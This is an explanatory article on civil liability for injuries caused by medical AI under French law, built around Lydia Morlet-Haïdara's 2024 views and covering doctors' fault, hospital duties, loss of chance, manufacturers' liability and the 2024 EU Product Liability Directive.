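# Lydia Morlet-Haïdara on civil liability for harm caused by medical AI in French law

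## Lydia Morlet-Haïdara and the question of who answers for medical AI

Civil liability is the duty to compensate a person for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment or professional discipline. In French medicine it usually depends on fault, so an injured patient has to show that a doctor or hospital fell short of the conduct the law expects. Patients can also claim against the manufacturer of a defective product or, for some serious accidents, seek payment from public funds. Lawmakers and judges developed these rules for harm caused by people, often using instruments that an expert can take apart afterwards. The rules apply less easily to software that has learned from large collections of data to read scans or calculate doses, and French jurists disagree about the legal consequences when such software contributes to an injury.

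The jurist Lydia Morlet-Haïdara directs the Institut Droit et Santé (Health Law Institute) at Université Paris Cité. She was writing about medical accidents well before AI became a subject for health lawyers.

### Career and writings

In 2014 Morlet-Haïdara was a maître de conférences, roughly a senior lecturer, at Université Paris Descartes, now part of Université Paris Cité. The university runs the Institut Droit et Santé jointly with Inserm, the national institute for medical research. Inserm appointed her director of the institute from 1 September 2019 (Inserm, 2019) and extended her term to 31 December 2029 (Inserm, 2024). Medical liability is one of the institute's traditional subjects and health technology is a newer one, according to the *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité IDS* (2024) by Hcéres, the public body that evaluates French research. The institute offers a diploma in medical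 litigation and a masterclass on AI and health law. James (2023), who spoke at the masterclass in 2020–21, lists it as hers. The institute also publishes the *Journal du Droit de la Santé et de l'Assurance-Maladie*, a health law journal with more than six thousand subscribers.

Morlet-Haïdara gave her views on medical AI in the slides of a talk dated 20 June 2024, *La regulation de l'intelligence artificelle en santé en France et en Europe* (Morlet-Haïdara, 2024). The slides cover patients' rights, data protection, the rules on medical devices and the new European legislation. Compensation takes up part of one slide out of fifteen, where she discusses two European liability texts that she still described as drafts, so her conclusions about who should pay are brief. In an undated MedShake Studio podcast, she discusses the related subject of patients' place in the development of health AI.

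The earlier work that bears most on AI is a case note. Bacache, Morlet-Haïdara and Welsch (2014), in *Responsabilité et indemnisation*, each commented on a recent ruling. Morlet-Haïdara discussed the case of a woman left paralysed on one side by the removal of a cyst from inside her skull. The surgeon was not at fault, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, refused her compensation from public funds, partly because paralysis was a foreseeable complication of the operation. Morlet-Haïdara objected to much of the reasoning and asked judges to apply the public scheme more generously. She did not want them to drop foreseeability altogether, because she feared that public funds could not cover the expense.

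That case did not involve AI, but some AI injuries may well resemble it, with a badly hurt patient, a doctor who did nothing wrong, and an argument about whether the public should pay. The note also helps explain why Morlet-Haïdara, in the slides, approves of a European proposal that keeps fault as the basis of AI liability. Her reason is that this fits the Kouchner law of 4 March 2002, which made fault the general condition of medical liability in France and created ONIAM, the public office that compensates serious medical accidents without fault. She seems to treat AI as something to fit into the 2002 system, and in the slides she does not call for replacing it.

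### AI as a tool of care

The slides begin with consent. Article L. 1111-4 of the French Public Health Code requires the patient's consent for any medical act, treatment, intervention or investigation. Morlet-Haïdara says that a doctor whose patient has agreed to a scan does not need a second consent to run AI software on the images, because the software is only a tool for delivering the care.

She finds support in the bioethics law of 2 August 2021, which added article L. 4001-3 to the code. Under this article, a health professional who decides to use a medical device whose algorithm has learned from massive data must make sure that the patient knows. Since the text leaves the decision to the professional, she concludes that the professional does not need the patient's consent. She adds that the European texts do not mention the question.

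The lawyer and law professor Lina Williatte reads the 2021 law differently. In a November 2023 debate held by the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, the doctors' professional body, and recorded in its *La responsabilité médicale et l'exercice professionnel* (2023), she argued that a duty to inform brings with it a duty to obtain consent, because a patient who has been told can ask the doctor not to use AI. The wording favours Morlet-Haïdara, since the sentence she quotes mentions informing but not consent. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because Morlet-Haïdara also holds that the doctor should inform the patient early enough for the patient to object. They differ when the patient is informed and says nothing. Morlet-Haïdara would let the doctor go ahead, whereas Williatte would still require consent.

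Morlet-Haïdara limits her answer to the present. She writes that patients may one day have to consent to care that autonomous AI carries out, and she asks when, but does not propose a date. This reservation follows from her premise that the software is a tool because a doctor decides whether to use it and what to make of its output. A system that performs the act itself is no longer obviously a tool, and what it does starts to resemble the medical acts for which article L. 1111-4 already requires consent.

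The premise also matters for compensation, because nobody can sue a tool. *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a legal handbook from Éditions ENI, explains that a claim for fault requires someone who committed the fault, and that this must be a natural person or a legal entity such as a company. French law does not give AI legal personality, though some people have suggested it. A patient therefore has to find a doctor, a hospital or a manufacturer to sue. Beroujon (2026), in *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle par le médecin*, likewise finds that doctors' use of AI has so far brought no legal revolution, and that the classic rules adapt to it in the abstract.

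Adapting liability rules in the abstract is easier than identifying who is liable for a particular harm. A doctoral thesis that Université d'Artois (2026) announced for defence describes a diffuse liability behind the apparent autonomy of AI systems, spread between the producer and the user. Sénéchal (2023), in *Quelles responsabilités pour le recours à l'IA dans l'exploitation du robot ?*, makes a similar point about surgical robots. One firm may build the robot, another may supply its AI, and a third may provide the image that marks where to operate, which increases the number of possible defendants. Calling all of this a tool is legally correct, but it does not help the patient identify whose component failed.

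### An invented case

There were few real disputes when French lawyers began to discuss these questions. At the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins debate in November 2023, Nicolas Gombault, director of MACSF, a mutual insurer for health professionals, said the company did not yet know of any liability claim involving AI. An invented case makes the rules easier to follow.

In an invented case, a patient has a chest scan. AI software analyses the images and finds nothing suspicious. The radiologist also looks at the images, agrees with the software and reports the scan as normal. Eleven months later, doctors find a tumour in the patient's chest.

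**Variant.** Software calculates the dose of a treatment and gets it wrong, so that the patient receives too much.

The invented facts do not specify whether the tumour was already visible on the first scan, which affects what the patient can prove. They also do not specify whether the patient went to a public hospital or a private clinic, which determines the court that will hear the claim.

### What the patient has to prove

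A victim in French civil law must normally establish a harmful event (*fait générateur*), damage, and a causal link between the two. In a fault claim, the harmful event is the fault itself. In a claim against a manufacturer, it is the product's defect, which roughly means a lack of the safety that people may expect.

Damage is the easiest element for the patient to prove, because medical experts can describe a tumour that has grown, a heavier treatment or a worse prognosis. The other two elements are harder to prove because it is not always possible to explain why the machine produced its result, a problem that Morlet-Haïdara and many others call the "black box" effect.

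The first difficulty is proving the harmful event, whether a defect in the software or a fault by the radiologist. Many current systems learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal numerical values. An expert who runs the same scan through the same version of the software may get the same answer, but those values do not provide a reason that a radiologist could read and criticise. A wrong answer alone proves little, since good software and good radiologists both miss some tumours. To prove a defect, the patient would want to show that the system was badly designed, had learned from unsuitable images, or performed worse than its maker had promised. To prove a fault, the patient would have to show that the radiologist should have doubted the answer, but a radiologist who cannot see how the software reached it has little reason to doubt it. At the Conseil national de l'Ordre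 des médecins debate, the lawyer Maroussia Galpérine worried most about algorithms that correct their own errors, because the doctor will have no way of knowing what happened inside. She expected this to bring renewed attention to the liability of designers and manufacturers.

The causal link raises a different problem, because the patient has to compare what the radiologist wrote with what they would have written without a reassuring result on the screen. If nobody can reconstruct what the software picked up and what it ignored, it is hard to say whether a sound version would have flagged the tumour, or how much the software's result influenced the radiologist. The illness complicates things further, since the software did not cause the cancer and at worst helped to delay the treatment.

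The dose variant is easier on both counts, even if the software is just as opaque. A specialist can independently work out the correct dose and compare it with the one the patient received, and an overdose injures the body directly. So opacity disadvantages patients most in cases such as missed diagnoses, where the output is a judgement that nobody can recalculate and the disease was already causing harm.

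Morlet-Haïdara concludes that French law does not guarantee patients a right to an explanation of a medical AI system's decision. She points out that people already have a right to transparency about algorithms that public authorities use, such as Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. In medicine, she argues, publishing the source code would not be enough, because people need to understand the machine's decision. Article L. 4001-3 requires designers to make sure that users can understand how the system works, but she takes "users" to mean doctors rather than patients, and finds the text disappointing. She also thinks it awkward to make carers responsible for explaining a system that they did not build.

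The two European drafts on her liability slide addressed these gaps in the evidence through presumptions, rules that treat a fact as established until the other side disproves it. Both tied these presumptions to the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, which sets safety duties but no compensation rules. In Morlet-Haïdara's summary, a breach of the AI Act would let a court presume a defect under the product liability reform, and presume that the AI caused the damage under the AI Liability Directive. The European Union adopted the product liability reform in 2024, but the Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive in 2025. A patient who sues a doctor for fault therefore gets no help from that directive in proving the causal link.

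### Who pays, and which court decides

| Route | Who pays | What the patient must prove | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of a private doctor or clinic | The doctor or clinic, usually through an insurer | Fault, damage, causal link | Civil |
| Fault of a public hospital | The hospital or its insurer | Fault, damage, causal link | Administrative |
| Defective product | The manufacturer or its insurer | Defect, damage, causal link | Civil |
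| National solidarity | ONIAM, from public funds | A serious accident, directly due to care, with abnormal consequences, for which nobody is liable | Administrative after public care, civil after private care |

The last column reflects a division much older than AI. A law of August 1790 barred ordinary judges from interfering with the administration, and France later developed separate administrative courts, headed by the Conseil d'État, to hear claims against public bodies, including public hospitals. Patients in a public hospital use a public service and sign no contract with the doctors who treat them, and when the service injures them they normally claim against the hospital. A doctor in private practice has a private-law relationship with the patient. In the *Mercier* ruling of 1936, the Cour de cassation described that relationship as a contract under which the doctor promises conscientious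 and attentive care in line with established science, but not a cure. Disputes about private care, in a surgery or a clinic, therefore go to the civil courts.

For decades the two sets of judges developed medical liability separately, and Olson and Argente (2005), in *Responsabilité, assurance et solidarité en matière sanitaire*, describe intense and sometimes heated exchanges between them. In 1993 the Conseil d'État allowed compensation without fault for an exceptional risk of treatment, in the case of a patient left paralysed by an examination of the arteries. In 2000 the Cour de cassation refused all compensation for accidents of that kind. The time limits also differed. Bacache and colleagues recall that a patient had four years to claim against a public hospital and thirty against a private doctor.

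The Kouchner law unified the rules for public and private care. The same conditions of liability apply to both, as the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins stresses in its bulletin, and so does the same time limit of ten years from when the injury stabilises. The law also created regional conciliation commissions, which can examine accidents from either sector and give an opinion on who should pay. If a commission finds fault, the insurer of the person at fault has four months to make an offer, according to the legal department of AP-HP, the public hospitals of Paris. Patients do not have to use the commissions, whose opinions are not binding.

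The law left the civil and administrative courts separate. In the invented case, a patient scanned at a private clinic can sue the radiologist, the clinic and the software's manufacturer in the same civil court, while a patient scanned at a public hospital must sue the hospital in an administrative court and the manufacturer in a civil one. The two courts may then have to decide, from the same scan and unexplained result, whether the error lay in the reading or in the software, and they could reach different answers.

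## Fault of doctors and hospitals

In the 2024 slides, Morlet-Haïdara does not separately analyse when a doctor or hospital is at fault in using AI, but her remarks on other subjects suggest her views. She approves of fault as the basis of liability and observes that the AI Act's duty to supervise a system in use may fall on the doctor. She seems to expect doctors to remain responsible for the care and to supervise the software as part of their job. She does not say how much supervision is enough, so that question has to be answered under the general law of medical liability.

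### Errors and faults

Under article L. 1142-1, I of the Public Health Code, health professionals, and the establishments where they treat patients, are liable for the harmful consequences of prevention, diagnosis or care only if they committed a fault. A radiologist who misreads a scan is therefore liable only if the misreading was a fault. The text, which French Business Law's *Article L1142-1 of the French Public Health Code* reproduces in French and English, makes exceptions for defects in health products and for infections caught in hospital. The establishment is liable for such infections unless it proves an outside cause.

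A careful doctor can make an error without being at fault or owing the patient compensation. The doctors' code of ethics keeps the *Mercier* standard of conscientious care based on established science, and adds help from competent third parties where necessary. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the Cour de cassation treats an error as a fault only when the doctor departed from the established science of the time.

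Software does not change this rule. Professionals who use AI are not subject to a special liability regime, according to *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by France's health quality authority (HAS) and data protection authority (CNIL). They remain fully responsible, including for using the tool and for the degree of autonomy they allow it.

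Stéphane Oustric of the Ordre des médecins sounds less sure. In *L'IA, c'est un service rendu aux patients*, an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he calls liability for AI errors a complex question that nobody has settled. The Ordre has voted twice for a specific article in the code of ethics, which still needed approval from the ministry and the Conseil d'État at the time of the interview. The two positions are compatible because the rule is clear enough but leaves open what a careful doctor does with an algorithm's answer.

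### Following the software, or overruling it

The radiologist in the invented case agreed with software that had found no tumour, but that agreement is not a defence. A court would ask an expert what a careful radiologist would have seen on the same images. If the tumour was plain to see, the radiologist was at fault regardless of the software's result. Santiago and Le Coz (2025), in *Confiance excessive dans les chatbots génératifs, l'indépendance du médecin est-elle en péril*, likewise hold that doctors cannot escape responsibility by blaming the design of the algorithm.

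In 2015, the doctors' national disciplinary chamber decided a case in which a 28-month-old child died after a doctor relied entirely on a blood oxygen monitor, without checking whether the child was breathing. Disciplinary proceedings do not award compensation, but as AP-HP's *Les responsabilités à l'hôpital* explains, the same facts can give rise to several kinds of liability. A court hearing a compensation claim would probably find fault easily on these facts, because the doctor could easily have checked the device.

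AI is often harder to check, and doctors can come to trust it over their own judgement, a tendency Santiago and Le Coz call "automation bias". They cite a warning from the Académie nationale de médecine that frequent good answers make doctors less alert to bad ones, and suggest that doctors keep chatbots for the most complex cases. That might work for chatbots, but it would defeat the purpose of software that hospitals buy to help with routine scans. If trials have shown that a program finds tumours that radiologists miss, it is also legally difficult to call a doctor careless for trusting it. The dispute would then be about whether the doctor had good reasons to trust it for this patient.

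Now suppose that the software marks a spot on the scan and the radiologist dismisses it as an old scar, but it is the tumour. Geny, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that caregivers must have the right to refuse an AI recommendation they think mistaken. Overruling the software is therefore not a fault in itself, and the test is again whether a careful radiologist would have investigated the spot. The marked image gives the patient better evidence, because it shows that the radiologist was warned. But Santiago and Le Coz point out that constant alerts wear down a doctor's attention, and an expert who looks only at the one alert that proved correct will judge the radiologist too harshly. The expert also needs to know how often the software raised false alarms.

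These two situations give doctors an incentive to defer to the software, even though deferring is no defence. If a doctor wrongly agrees with the software, the record shows two matching opinions, rather than the ignored warning it would show if the doctor had wrongly overruled it. Some doctors may well defer for that reason.

### Using the wrong tool, or no tool

A fault in choosing the software is often easier to prove than a fault in reading the scan, because the evidence is in documents. Renner and colleagues explain that AI with a medical purpose normally needs CE marking, the European conformity mark, before doctors use it on patients. The exceptions are clinical investigations and, under strict conditions, devices that a hospital makes for its own patients. Users must also use the system only for its intended purpose and follow the supplier's instructions. A doctor who pastes a patient's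 results into a general chatbot and follows its diagnosis, or who runs software for adults on a child's scan, would struggle to defend that choice. The patient would still have to show that the choice caused the harm.

A CE-marked tool may still be unsuitable for a particular patient. Desmoulin (2024), in *The black box and the physician*, drew on 15 interviews with professionals in cancer care and research, and on evaluation forms from seven neurologists who had tried a prototype for multiple sclerosis. The participants cared much more about the data used to train a system, and how its makers had validated it, than about its internal logic. All of them were involved in AI projects, so they may be better informed than most doctors, but their questions are a plausible guide to what a careful user should ask. After an accident, an expert can ask the same questions without having to work out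 the system's internal logic.

Geny and colleagues think a doctor could eventually be at fault for not using AI. As AI becomes part of the standard of care, they expect that patients may sue doctors who ignore a tool with excellent results. They would let the doctor answer that other information was enough to treat the patient properly. The legal test is established science, not common practice. Renner and colleagues cite a July 2025 survey in which 65% of 110 public health establishments already used AI, but this figure covers all sorts of systems and does not show that any of them improves diagnosis. A patient would need good evidence for a particular tool, available to that doctor on the date of the scan.

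### The hospital's own faults

Hospitals can commit faults of their own. Geny and colleagues give the example of poor maintenance. Renner and colleagues also cover purchasing, checks that a system suits local conditions, staff training, organisation of care and performance monitoring. A hospital might replace its scanner and never test whether the software still works on the new images, or it might give radiologists too little time to read each scan independently. In either case the fault is the hospital's, and the radiologist may have been as careful as the circumstances allowed.

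Their draft distinguishes the "deployer", who decides to use the system and arranges training and oversight, from the "user", who operates it. In a hospital these are usually different people, while a doctor in private practice is often both. A hospital that builds its own medical AI is also the provider under the AI Act, so it has at least some of a supplier's obligations.

The draft could become useful evidence for patients. It separates legal obligations from recommendations, but provides that its "standard" recommendations may serve as a reference in litigation. A patient could compare what the hospital did with what HAS advised, although departing from a recommendation would not automatically be a fault.

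Geny and colleagues think French law cannot yet deal with doctors who have handed a task to an AI system that their hospital imposed on them and whose workings they do not know. This seems too pessimistic for patients. In a public hospital, the patient normally sues the hospital rather than the doctor, and can base the claim on poor organisation as well as a faulty reading. The problem matters more in a private clinic, where a self-employed radiologist and the clinic may blame each other.

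### What the missed tumour is worth

Suppose the expert finds that the tumour was visible on the first scan and that a careful radiologist would have reported it. The patient has proved a fault, but nobody can know whether earlier treatment would have cured them. French courts handle this uncertainty through loss of chance. They estimate how much the fault reduced the patient's probability of a better outcome, and award that fraction of full compensation.

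Say that the patient's total damage, including lost earnings, extra care and suffering, comes to 200,000 euros. Prompt treatment would have given a 70% chance of recovery, and treatment eleven months later gave 30%. The patient lost a 40% chance of recovery, so the award is:

200,000 × 0.40 = 80,000 euros

The radiologist does not pay the patient the other 120,000 euros, because the cancer might have done the same damage even if the report had been correct.

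Loss of chance helps a patient establish the causal link, but the patient must still prove fault. If the expert finds that a careful radiologist would also have missed the tumour, the radiologist was not at fault and owes nothing. The court does not award a smaller percentage to reflect doubts about fault. The patient then has to seek compensation for the eleven-month delay from the software's manufacturer or through no-fault compensation. The award would also be zero if the tumour was obvious but already incurable and earlier treatment would not have improved or prolonged the patient's life.

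The expert must now decide whether the imaginary careful radiologist reads the scan alone or with a reassuring software result on the screen. Older cases did not raise this question. If the result counts, bad software lowers the standard of care, because even careful people miss more when a usually reliable tool has found nothing. Leaving the result out means judging radiologists by a way of working that they may no longer follow. Renner and colleagues hold that the professional remains fully responsible, which suggests that the imaginary radiologist should read the scan alone.

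Beroujon, a judge at the administrative court in Bordeaux, used to chair regional conciliation commissions, so he knows medical claims both in and out of court. Speaking to surgeons in January 2026, he argued that the concrete search for a doctor's fault, unlike the abstract rules, could force a rethink of what the doctor, the expert and the judge each do, and even what they fundamentally are.

Radiologists used to read images themselves, and now they also decide how far to trust an AI's reading. Courts normally appoint an expert from the doctor's own specialty, but a radiologist may not be competent to assess how a program was tested, and one who uses AI to re-read the scan has the same problem of trust as the defendant. The judge also has to decide how much reliance on the AI was reasonable, which a medical expert cannot measure. The change seems greatest for the expert, since judges have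 always had to decide how much care the law should demand and have always depended on experts to do it.

### Duties to inform and to supervise

A patient who cannot prove a misreading might instead allege a failure to inform. Article L. 4001-3 of the Public Health Code requires the professional to tell the patient about the AI and to make sure that the patient learns of the interpretation that results from it.

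Parliament had considered stronger wording. Berta (2020), in *Amendement no 1469*, proposed that patients receive the information beforehand and that the system's actions and data be traceable. Deputies adopted the amendment, but neither requirement survived in the final article. Traceability would have been especially useful to an injured patient, since it could have shown which data the software used and what it did with them. Ménard (2021), in *Amendement no 547*, wanted doctors to use only algorithms they could read and understand, but the amendment fell.

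Morlet-Haïdara is also disappointed by what article L. 4001-3 does for human oversight. During the bioethics reform, the national ethics committee had promoted a "human guarantee", the principle that a person should always be alongside the machine, and lawmakers supposedly wrote it into the article. She does not explain her criticism in detail, but the sentence she quotes only requires the professional to inform the patient, not to check the software's answer.

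Morlet-Haïdara prefers article 14 of the AI Act, which requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to disregard the output or stop the system, and the article includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. She calls this a fine principle that is difficult to put into practice, and automation bias is one obvious reason for the difficulty.

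Neither article creates a right to compensation. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* notes that article L. 4001-3 has no sanction of its own, and the AI Act contains no compensation rules. The patient has to present the breach as a fault under the ordinary rules and prove that it caused harm. The AI Act's obligations also take effect in stages, so a hospital can breach one only once it applies.

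Failure to inform is the easier breach to establish. Geny and colleagues explain that the doctor has to prove that the patient received the information, and they advise doctors to note the use of AI in the medical file. Many may have no such proof, since 45% of professionals do not tell patients about their use of AI, according to the description of Morlet-Haïdara's MedShake Studio podcast.

The causal link is much harder to prove. If the patient in the invented case had known about the software and refused it, the radiologist would have read the same scan alone and might have missed the same tumour. A patient whose radiologist dismissed a correct warning without mentioning it has a stronger case, because that patient could have asked for a second opinion. Morlet-Haïdara considers it essential to inform the patient after the examination when, as here, the doctor and the software disagree.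 A court could treat the missed second opinion as a loss of chance.

Breaches of human oversight raise a similar problem. A patient who shows that a hospital never taught its radiologists about the software's known weaknesses would still have to show that training would probably have led them to find the tumour. If the designer was at fault, the patient can also sue it under article 1240 of the Civil Code. The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Usage d'un système d'IA* (2025) confirms that this general rule on fault applies to businesses in the AI sector and that any fault, however slight, is enough.

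### The help that patients did not get

The AI Liability Directive would have made some of this easier to prove. Sénéchal described it as rules of evidence for fault claims, which France could have combined with the existing provisions of the Public Health Code. It covered developers and professional users, including hospitals that run systems they did not build.

Under the Commission's 2022 text, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached the duty in question. If the patient proved a fault that was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court could also have presumed that it did. The patient would still have had to prove that the output led to the injury, so the presumption of causation was narrower than Morlet-Haïdara's one-line summary suggests.

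Morlet-Haïdara remarks only briefly, in brackets, that the directive's fault basis suits the Kouchner law, but her reasoning can be reconstructed. Under strict liability for AI, a patient whose doctor used software could have recovered damages from the doctor without proving fault, while a patient with the same injury whose doctor used no software would have had to prove it. The directive kept the fault requirement for both patients and changed only the evidence they needed.

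Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, were less impressed by the European liability proposals, objecting that they would apply only after harm had occurred and would probably have limited effect. The first objection applies to any compensation rule, but the second is stronger, at least for the scan. The preamble to the AI Liability Directive excluded cases where AI only advised and a person then decided, on the ground that the harm could be traced to a human act in the usual way. A radiologist who reads a scan with software closely fits that description. The presumption about causation would have been more useful if software had set and delivered a dose without human review.

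In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The patient in the invented case must therefore show that the tumour was visible, that a careful radiologist would have reported it, and that the delay deprived them of a real chance of recovery, which they can do without understanding the software.

The patient probably loses more in a claim against the hospital for bad purchasing, training or maintenance. The evidence is in the hospital's contracts, test results and maintenance records. The patient can ask a judge to order the hospital to disclose them. If it refuses, a civil judge may draw conclusions from the refusal but does not have to presume that the hospital was at fault.

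## Manufacturers' liability for defective AI

A patient who cannot prove that anyone was careless can still sue the company that made the software. In the 2024 slides, Morlet-Haïdara approves of the European reform of manufacturers' liability. She notes that the text, though not specific to AI, accommodates it better and protects victims better, partly because a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. She does not discuss how patients would fare under the older Civil Code rules, which will matter for years because they still govern software marketed before the reform takes effect.

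### When a wrong answer is a defect

Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, which date from 1998 and come from a 1985 European directive, make a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. Liability is strict and does not require a contract between the victim and the producer. "Producer" covers the maker of the finished product or of a component, a company that puts its own brand on the product, and whoever imports it into the European Union. If the victim cannot identify any of them, the seller or another professional supplier is liable instead, unless it names the producer or its own supplier within three months.

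The code defines a product as a movable thing and does not mention software. This definition covers AI inside a scanner as part of the scanner, but the maker of a program that hospitals use online could argue that it sells a service.

A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people may legitimately expect, given its presentation, its reasonable use and the date on which the producer put it into circulation. A wrong output does not prove a defect. If a manufacturer states that its program flags 95 of every 100 visible tumours, nobody can legitimately expect it to flag all 100, and the patient in the invented case may have had one of the five it misses.

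The patient therefore needs evidence about the program's results on many scans. Suppose tests show that on this hospital's model of scanner it flags only 80 tumours in 100. The program now falls short of its own presentation, and the figures also help with the causal link. If a sound version would have missed five of the same twenty tumours, the proportion of misses due to the defect is:

(20 − 5) / 20 = 75%

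If the program had flagged 92 tumours, the figure would be three misses in eight, or 37.5%, and the manufacturer could argue that a sound version would probably have missed this tumour too. French law sets no percentage for such cases. Judges may infer a fact from serious, precise and consistent indications, and have done so in vaccine claims.

If the patient succeeds, the manufacturer would presumably owe the same 80,000 euros as a careless radiologist, since the software did not cause the cancer either. Under the code, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the producer's liability, so a fault by the radiologist would not lower the patient's award against the manufacturer.

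### What certification proves

Morlet-Haïdara writes that most AI used in health care is a medical device, often in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess such a device before it can carry the CE mark. She adds that the ANSM, the French medicines and devices agency, gives final validation. This overstates its role, because the agency supervises the market rather than approving each device.

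The CE mark does not protect the manufacturer from a claim, because under article 1245-9 a producer can be liable even if it followed the applicable standards or had official authorisation. The mark is still useful evidence that the manufacturer met the safety rules, and a patient without their own test results will find that evidence hard to rebut.

The technical file behind the CE mark may help the patient more than the mark itself. It records the software's intended purpose and clinical performance, and the manufacturer must keep collecting information about problems after sale. If the manufacturer tested the program only on adults but marketed it for children, or if other hospitals had reported the same type of missed tumour, the patient has much stronger evidence of a defect than a single wrong answer.

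### Undiscoverable defects and changing software

A producer is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The producer's own ignorance is not enough. France has removed this defence for products derived from the human body, but not for software.

A manufacturer can detect an error in its AI without being able to explain it. For example, it can find out that its program misses tumours on a certain scanner by running it on enough scans from that scanner, even if it does not know why. Manufacturers may plead that nobody can see inside a black box, but this defence fits better where no test available at the time could have revealed the problem.

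Another defence, more dangerous for patients, frees the producer from liability if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Duffourc and Gerke (2023), in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps*, explain that manufacturers frequently "lock" opaque models on release, so that the same input always gives the same output. Any defect in a locked model is therefore present from the start, but an adaptive program, which continues to learn from new data, may be safe when sold and unsafe two years later. Only its condition on the day of sale matters under the 1998 rules.

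### The 2024 directive

The draft reform Morlet-Haïdara described is now *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or online, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. An organisation that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a hospital that writes its own diagnostic program could be one.

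When the text was still a proposal, Sénéchal pointed out that manufacturers can keep control of a product long after sale through software updates and connected services. Under the final text, a manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control, and the court assesses the product's safety when that control ends rather than at the time of sale. The manufacturer can no longer plead that a defect arose after sale if it came from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The undiscoverable-defect defence survives, but it fails if scientific knowledge gained during the period of control made the defect discoverable.

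Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Morlet-Haïdara describes this requirement as an adaptation to generative AI, which "can evolve alone", but learning after sale and generating text or images are separate abilities. A locked chatbot, for example, changes only when its developer changes it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

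The patient still bears the burden of proof, but the directive lightens it. Once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. In the scan case, an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible, together with the software's negative result, might be enough for the patient to obtain test data and reports of similar errors.

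A court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage suffered;
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that the defect, the causal link, or both are likely. The preamble cites machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

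The patient who received an overdose gains most. If the software calculated ten times the correct dose from correct data, the malfunction is obvious, and an overdose injury is typical of that malfunction. The manufacturer's best defence would be to argue that someone entered the wrong weight, but the patient could still ask why the program accepted it.

The missed tumour is still a difficult case, because one miss by a program with a known error rate is not an obvious malfunction. The patient would rely on the rule for complex cases and on figures like those above, where 75% should count as "likely" and 37.5% probably should not. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, and the patient could argue that cancer-detection software has a similar purpose. But the failure is only one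 factor in the assessment, and most people know that screening misses some cancers.

### Does every breach of the AI Act count?

In the slides, Morlet-Haïdara explains the presumption of defect by saying that any breach of the AI Act "will constitute a defect". That overstates the rule. The patient must prove the breach, and it must concern a mandatory product safety requirement that protects against the harm suffered. Failing to test a tumour detector's accuracy should qualify, but failing to register it in a European database probably would not. A hospital that neglects its own duty to supervise the software may be at fault, but that does not make the software defective. Even after the patient proves a breach that qualifies, the manufacturer can try to show that the product was safe, and the patient must still establish that the defect caused the harm.

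The AI Act's start dates narrow the presumption further. The slides say the Act applies from 2026, but that was the general date. For AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs outside certification, the Act originally set 2 August 2027. Amendments the European Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 move this to 2 August 2028. The Conseil de l'Union européenne's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026) records that the Council had already committed to accepting the same wording. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

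The amendments also let the Commission limit AI Act duties where other product legislation protects people equally well, and the medical device rules are an obvious candidate. This should not leave patients much worse off, because the medical device rules already apply and are also mandatory safety requirements, so breaching them can support the same presumption.

Morlet-Haïdara's slides are also wrong to say that the AI Act does not apply to "open access" AI such as ChatGPT. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act, including providing technical documentation and information for companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties on risk. The Act has partial exemptions for open-source models, but public access alone does not exempt a model. She is closer to the truth about medical safety duties. A chatbot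 that its developer does not intend for medical use is not a medical device, so the high-risk rules normally do not apply to it. They do apply to a company that turns the same model into a diagnostic tool.

Under the 2024 directive, both the chatbot and the diagnostic tool are products. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. The company cannot require an injured patient to sue the developer of the underlying model instead. The developer of an ordinary chatbot would point to its warnings against medical use. Those warnings lower what users may expect, but the court also considers reasonably foreseeable use, and developers can hardly call medical questions unforeseeable.

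### A late French law

France had to transpose the directive by 9 December 2026. Sacha Houlié, a member of the Assemblée nationale, asked the justice minister in December 2025 when Parliament would receive a bill, and whether it would be part of the wider reform of civil liability promised since 2017 (*Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). By early 2026 there was a draft, which the Paris Bar examined in its *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026).

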